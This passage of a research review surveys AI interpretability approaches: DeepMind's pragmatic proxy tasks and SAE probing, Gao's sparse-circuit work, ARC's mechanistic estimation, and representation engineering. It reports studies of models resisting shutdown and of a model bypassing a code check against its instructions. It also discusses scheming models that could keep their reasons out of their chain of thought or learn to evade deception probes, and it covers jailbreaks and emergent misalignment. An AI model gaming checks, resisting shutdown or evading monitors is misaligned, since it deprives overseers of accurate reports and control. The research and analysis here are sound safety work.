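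DeepMind's experiments can't settle whether a model with a job to finish will avoid shutdown when nobody has told it not to. Moving the shutdown to after the task removes the conflict between instructions, but it also removes any reason to avoid shutdown for the task's sake. The coarse explanation is therefore sufficient for judging whether the model's behaviour shows that it values its own survival, but not for predicting whether it would avoid shutdown to finish a task.

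### Harder cases

In 2026, researchers applied the same simple methods to other suspicious behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) lists ten cases, including this one, in which researchers found a benign explanation for something that had looked alarming. It also warns that many motives can produce the same behaviour, and that changing a prompt can affect more than the experimenter intended.

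*Model Incrimination* (2026), which calls simple methods "highly effective", describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library, but errors already in the library blocked its changes. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, which violated its instructions. The researchers suspected laziness and correctly predicted that the workarounds would become steadily rarer as they reduced the number of errors. It was harder to find out whether the model knew that the user would object. When the researchers let it choose how widely reviewers would look at its work, it showed no sign of choosing a narrow review to hide its shortcuts. But it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice, and the paper says that confounds like these limit its confidence that the model didn't know.

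Behaviour with several causes is harder still to explain. *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a study that two members of the DeepMind team advised, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose surveillance technology was helping to persecute an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the company's documents lowered this to 35%, but the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several other factors too. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only once other factors were gone, so testing one factor at a time would have wrongly ruled out the country as a cause.

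All these investigations begin with the chain of thought, so they require it to be readable and at least roughly faithful. They are becoming easier to run. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) introduces an AI agent that recreates an incident, proposes explanations and runs controlled experiments to distinguish between them.

### Why the team gave SAEs lower priority

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation never matches the original exactly. Researchers measured progress by this reconstruction error, often by how much worse a model's predictions got when it ran on the reconstructed activations. An error of zero would have been easy to interpret, but the team couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do, or how low it needed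 to be.

So the team turned to a proxy task. A plain probe uses the whole activation vector and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this and so do better on unfamiliar examples. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from the team, reported testing this prediction. They trained probes on a Gemma 2 model to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on different requests with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

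The plain probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These scored less than 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test requests, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore seem almost lossless and still lack information that matters when conditions change.

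Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks. For each task, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, an SAE probe did best in 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In one example of how they can fail, a feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

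The result also depended on how much work the researchers put into the alternatives. SAE probes beat the other probes on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token, then fell to 8.7% when the other probes did too. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

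None of this proves that features are the wrong level of description. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a network's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether a perfect SAE should have outperformed the plain probe. They had also used SAEs to clean up their data. A feature that responded to question marks led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, a difference that the plain probe might otherwise have learned.

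The team kept SAEs for this kind of discovery. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. SAEs are therefore useful for finding failures that nobody has thought to ask about, which is where compositional modeling is weakest.

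### Objections and replies

Researchers can overfit to a proxy task. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and to change the task when they find one. That helps with flaws people can find today, but nobody can yet check a proxy against the future models it stands for.

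The shutdown case has a related weakness. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that investigations in badly designed settings often uncover flaws in the setting, such as conflicting instructions, rather than the model's motives. Methods that take little effort may have worked so well on shutdown resistance partly because the setting had a simple flaw to find, which a real incident might not have.

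The blogger yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the pragmatic approach tries to judge research both by how well it helps us understand a model and by how much it improves a metric, but the metric ends up determining which research survives. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of examining a network's internals, then compete with simpler methods that don't require it. The team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. The reply is convincing for tasks like that, though the team admits that some solutions amounted to a clever search of the training data. It is less convincing for steering, which the team describes as control rather than understanding.

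Others worry that short-term tests discourage basic science, because nobody can predict which curiosity will lead to a breakthrough. The team concedes that this "might be true" and that its own members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task, though researchers can decide to continue. The team is arguing about where the next researcher should go, and it believes that curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. But it also admires a small Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, that explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end.

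## The view that safety needs explanation down to the mechanism

In December 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing to pursue full reverse-engineering, with the goal of completely understanding how networks work. Gao admits that this might not be possible but thinks the benefits would justify the attempt.

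### The case for mechanism

Important hypotheses about a model can predict the same behaviour. A scheming model, meaning one that behaves well only so that it can pursue other goals later, may give the same answers in a test as an honest model. If it can recognise tests, running more of them won't help. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger, which displays the program's internal state, can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. DeepMind's shutdown experiments did separate two motives by changing the prompt, but the researchers got the idea from Gemini's chain of thought, and a scheming model might leave its reasons out of its chain of thought.

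Rare behaviour is also hard to catch by testing. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, describes a network that produces some output only when three independent conditions hold, each on about one in a million inputs. Estimating how often this happens just by running the network takes roughly $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples. ARC hopes to estimate the rate of catastrophic behaviour in a similar way, without needing even one example of it.

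Gao also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, so a safety method that works today may stop working. Software repairs made by changing settings until the fault goes away are fragile in the same way. If developers know why a method works, they can better predict which changes will break it.

A commenter on Gao's post noted that many practical safety methods find a signal, such as a probe's output, and then try to improve it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires, training can reduce the penalty by making the model more honest, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe misses it. The commenter thinks it is safer to use the signal only to choose between training methods than to train on it directly, but that the same problem would still develop, only more slowly. A mechanistic explanation would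 let developers find the cause and fix it. It might also be harder to fool, though the commenter gives no experimental evidence for this.

None of this shows that coarser methods will fail. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's research as a backup plan.

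### Training networks with few connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others and often takes part in several unrelated computations. To try to prevent this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with a fully connected network and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Having so few connections per neuron makes it hard for training to spread one concept across many places.

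To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. They then gave every node in the network an on/off switch. Each node was much smaller than an attention head: one neuron, one channel inside a head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared store. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task to a fixed standard, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze each node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input.

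The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers reversed the test, freezing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the point where the closing mark belongs.

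A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so it computes the average of a signal that is active at each opening bracket. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, its estimate of the nesting depth is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n} .$$

Another head applies a threshold to this number, and the model closes two brackets if the number exceeds it. The formula implies that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested, and that a very long nested list would look flat because $n$ is so large. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full sparse model, and the long-list error also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. This is probably the paper's best evidence for Gao's general argument, because the researchers could predict from the mechanism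 where the behaviour would fail. The 26-head circuit for name completion did not allow such predictions.

Gao's post compares the sparse circuits with Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each head in that earlier circuit has 64 channels, and the circuit leaves the MLP layers unexplained, whereas the sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing network, while the OpenAI researchers trained theirs to be easy to explain.

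Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply matrices with few zeros. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that they will ever match the most capable models, and Barez and colleagues say that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

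One way round this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with the other type of mark rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, but their experiments concern only punctuation.

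### Small circuits that the network doesn't use

Searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that differs from what the network does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. One task was to follow a name with "he" or "she", and the search found a circuit of about 10 nodes for it. Drori then tried a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes.

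Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can pass this test by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. Many of the 77 circuits that met the target gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

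Drori blames the search procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Some of the trouble may also come from Drori's change to the method, setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness.

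Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. Then they restored the weight only at the places the program identified. They counted a weight as interpretable if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters,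 not how it combines with others.

It may be possible to get some of these benefits without training a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix $W$ from an existing network and approximate it as a product,

$$W \approx AB ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ consist mostly of zeros. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can test it like a node in a sparse model. For equally accurate replacements, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, though they had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. In Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced a single matrix.

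### Turning an explanation into a proof

Drori's shortcut circuits passed every test on the sentences used to find them. A proof would cover all possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an explanation can shorten such a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

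The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up in value, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network $M$ of this design,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M .$$

Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The record of that run makes up most of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the run's arithmetic operations.

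The longest proof tries all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer whenever all the remaining places hold copies of one smaller number, it is also right when they hold a mixture, so the program needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation and set whatever it leaves out to worst-case values instead of averages.

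| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging step described below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows take about the same amount of computation, and the difference between them comes from a fact about the mechanism. Suppose the program needs the smallest possible value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ but can't afford to try every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. It could find the two minimums separately and add them, but they may occur at different values of $y$, which makes the result too pessimistic. If $g$ hardly depends on $z$, the program can do better by moving the average of $g$ over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

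$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)] .$$

The second minimum is now close to zero, so the program loses little by computing it separately. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts of the network behave like $g$.

They also found that, even among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, recommends.

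The short proof is weak as a safety guarantee. The network is almost always right, but the proof allows it to be wrong three times in ten. The main obstacle to better proofs is that small errors compound. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, and the errors were small in practice. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in a real network. More layers would give errors more chances to combine, and proofs of this kind still seem to be confined to small networks trained on toy tasks.

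### Tiny networks that resist explanation

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, mostly pursues estimates instead of guarantees. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from observing its outputs. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone hoping to understand a network completely.

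ARC has an exact standard for complete understanding, measured in bits. The surprise of the explanation, plus the surprise that remains in the network's performance given the explanation, should be no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. An easier standard is to estimate the network's accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

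The smallest network ARC analysed in the post has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights that this network should fail on about one pair in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

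ARC learned a good deal about the 432-parameter network, including that some of its neurons compute the largest number so far with one recent number left out. ARC used this idea to build a better, slightly larger network by hand, which was 99% accurate. But it couldn't use what it knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

One reader who took up the challenge found a simple formula that accounts for more than 99% of the variation in four of the 16 neurons. Another split the network's operation into a series of linear steps, which are much easier to analyse, and found that the network works quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. ARC asked this second reader to derive the network's accuracy from the analysis, and the reader was still working on it when the discussion ended.

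In May 2026 ARC reported more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. The method starts from a bell-shaped approximation of the activations and tracks how each layer distorts it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it was often slower in practice because ARC hadn't optimised the code. It did especially well on rare events, and its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability even when an event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure.

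Training creates specific patterns that this approximation misses, so the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and has yet to work out the inductive step, which would go from each stage of training to the next. ARC has since set up a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### The hidden-structure objection

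One reader of Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about a network, the reader argued, no one can achieve it, because networks absorb more detail from the world than anyone could hold in their head. Gao might reply that the person can take time over each question and look up only the relevant details. But a perfect answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network overturns it. For example, someone who found the mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests would still need an account of the whole network to show that none of the remaining weights can override that mechanism under some unusual condition.

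Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods but still uncertain. The reader was once more hopeful about this aim but lost confidence because of results like those from the name-completion circuit, where some attention heads make the right answer less likely and others compensate for deleted heads. The reader also asked why this weaker aim should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

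The sparse models partly address the first point because they limit where hidden structure can exist. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher could check the other 32, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that they could understand this circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections. The parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

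ARC responds that no person needs to hold the details. It wants an algorithm to find the explanation and use it to make predictions, and it doubts that "interpretability" is the right name for this. *Returning to ARC* describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. ARC's director thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. The director gives this less than even odds.

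Even an algorithm might have to break the explanation into too many pieces. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether each small region of inputs could have a good explanation even if no good explanation covered all the regions together. ARC analyzed its 10-parameter network region by region, and warns that the number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks.

The two approaches differ in when they stop. DeepMind's team stops once an explanation is good enough for the task. Gao wants researchers to keep subjecting explanations to stricter tests, and says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest ones available. Such tests give the field a way to measure progress, but the scores also show how far the work is from supporting a safety decision. The reader who raised the objection still wants most of this research to continue, partly because it seems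 more likely to apply to very different future systems, and suspects that the two sides may not disagree much about what to do. ARC's director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

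## The view that explanation should start from high-level structure

Gao and ARC both hope to explain a network's behaviour by working upwards from its smallest parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should instead start with patterns that involve many neurons at once. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop.

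### The complex-systems argument

A complex system has a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale regularities. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that neural networks are complex systems too, and that their power comes from this complexity. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

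They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole network, but a single query may still have a short answer. The steam-plant program, for example, needed only a very small model to answer the question about efficiency.

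Models also often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, cite a 2016 experiment that showed this for image-recognition networks and later work with similar results for language models. They call these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That seems too strong, because each layer in these networks adds to a shared store, so later layers still receive most of the information when one layer is missing. GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit also still works without its name movers, and researchers could explain why in terms of individual heads.

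In another version of the argument, neurons are like transistors. Someone can know how a transistor works without knowing what program a computer is running, and the same program can run on a computer built from different parts. Researchers can likewise change the simple formula that each neuron applies to its input, retrain the network, and usually get much the same behaviour. But the comparison may also count against explanations based on directions in activation space, which could be closer to bits in memory than to lines of a program. Some alignment researchers suspect that large networks have no accurate general description above the level of directions and simple functions of them. If they are right, any higher-level description would be a rough approximation.

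Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the returns from mechanistic work have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote this before Gao and colleagues published the sparse-model circuits later in 2025.

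### What neuroscience methods found in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

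Jonas and Kording first damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first image. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Other transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A probe can mislead in the same way, by finding activity in a trained model that correlates with an output but has no direct role in producing it.

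The coarser methods didn't do much better. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity within regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's, and found some real influences but missed others. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

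Jonas and Kording had hoped to recover the hierarchy that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most of this description ignores individual transistors, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But summaries of the chip's large-scale activity also failed to reveal the hierarchy, so the study doesn't support starting from the top. Jonas and Kording thought that better theories would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single operation, which is difficult when the chip is running a whole game.

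### Representation engineering

Language models make such experiments easier, because a researcher can write two prompts that differ in only one respect. Representation engineering relies on this. Zou and colleagues took the idea from a school of neuroscience that explains thought by patterns of activity across populations of neurons, instead of by connections between particular ones. To study honesty, for example, a researcher would:

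1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one asks for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one.
2. Run the model on both prompts in each pair and record the activations at the same layer, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$.
3. Find a direction that captures the differences. The simplest choice is their average over $n$ pairs,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

4. Read the concept in a new activation $h$ by computing $v \cdot h$, which is larger the further $h$ points in that direction.
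5. Steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative $\lambda$ reverses the effect.

Zou and colleagues mostly used the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of the average. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. They warned that reading a direction shows only a correlation, so a researcher should also strengthen or suppress the direction and check whether the behaviour changes.

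Zou and colleagues' best-known results concern TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Three sizes of Llama 2 averaged 32% accuracy when the researchers took the answer each model rated most likely as text, and 47% when they asked the model how true each answer was. Choosing the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction gave 57 to 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The researchers concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. The results do suggest that the activations contained information missing from the answers, but they don't establish dishonesty, because a model isn't necessarily asserting the continuation it rates as likely.

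Some of this has held up well, as the single direction behind refusals shows, but not every behaviour has such a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that it works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours and pushes some individual answers the wrong way. Braun thinks a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) also list reliability as an open problem, along with controlling several concepts at once and preserving the model's general performance.

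It is now possible to predict where steering will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread inside each group:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)} .$$

The denominator is the sum of the variances within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio meant that the extracted direction was close to the true one. A researcher can calculate the ratio before relying on the simplification, which makes it a little like the Reynolds number. But it applies to a whole dataset and doesn't identify the individual inputs on which steering will backfire. The tests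 also used only multiple-choice questions.

### Describing a model by its character

Since 2025 researchers have used directions to describe the character a model presents to its users, which is broader than a single concept. They had already found features for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), secrecy and sarcasm, and adding these to the activations produced the corresponding behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters by telling three models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They gave each role the same 240 questions under five different instructions and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Repeating the procedure with 240 traits gave a similar result,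 with "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. Models stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. To test whether drift affects harmful behavior, the researchers put a model into one of the roles in the first turn and then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis doesn't fully explain the harmful answers, because the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant but the demon is more harmful.

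They then limited the drift directly. With $v$ now standing for the axis and $\tau$ for a minimum position along it, they replaced each activation by

$$h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0) .$$

This intervention raises any activation below the minimum to the minimum and leaves the others unchanged. In the two models tested, it cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests.

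Character also helps explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to write insecure code or give bad car advice may start recommending crimes or expressing a wish to control people. To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

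The OpenAI researchers found this high-level explanation with SAEs, a tool that Hendrycks and Hiscott had dismissed a month earlier. The researchers say SAEs let them find it faster than simpler kinds of representation engineering. That fits the DeepMind team's view that SAEs are most useful when nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a general claim from such findings. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. Post-training, which makes it a useful assistant, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such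 code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the prompt asks for insecure code, someone who writes it is just following instructions, and models trained on these examples don't become broadly misaligned.

With a circuit description, a researcher can predict what will happen if they change a neuron in the existing network, but not how training on code will alter the model's answers about politics. A complete mechanistic theory of training might predict that, but nobody has one. In this case, researchers can use the coarser description to answer a safety question that they can't currently answer with the finer one.

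Some evidence supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotion equally well in models before and after post-training. Lu and colleagues ran one model's role-play answers through its pre-trained version and found nearly the same main directions. These results show that post-training reuses existing representations, but not that a persona controls everything the assistant does.

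*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the persona idea more directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. For a model trained only on harmless stories, the rates were 0.9% and 0%.

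The persona selection model does not easily explain this result, because the characters were all human and the language model was only writing stories on request. A story about a spiteful adviser should reveal little about the Assistant, for the same reason that requested insecure code is harmless. But in other experiments in the study, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful characters, than from dismissive ones. Character therefore still seems to be a useful level of description, even if this account of how training shapes it is incomplete.

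Marks and colleagues discuss other awkward cases. Models make mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of apparent nonsense can make them comply with harmful requests. They reply that the network is still portraying the Assistant, but badly, like an author who gets a fact wrong or writes while drunk. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can blame almost any inhuman behaviour on poor execution. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they are unsure how complete the account is.

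### Whether high-level descriptions miss the edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that mechanistic explanations compress a network into something a person can understand. They argue that this keeps the general patterns but loses the long tail of unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

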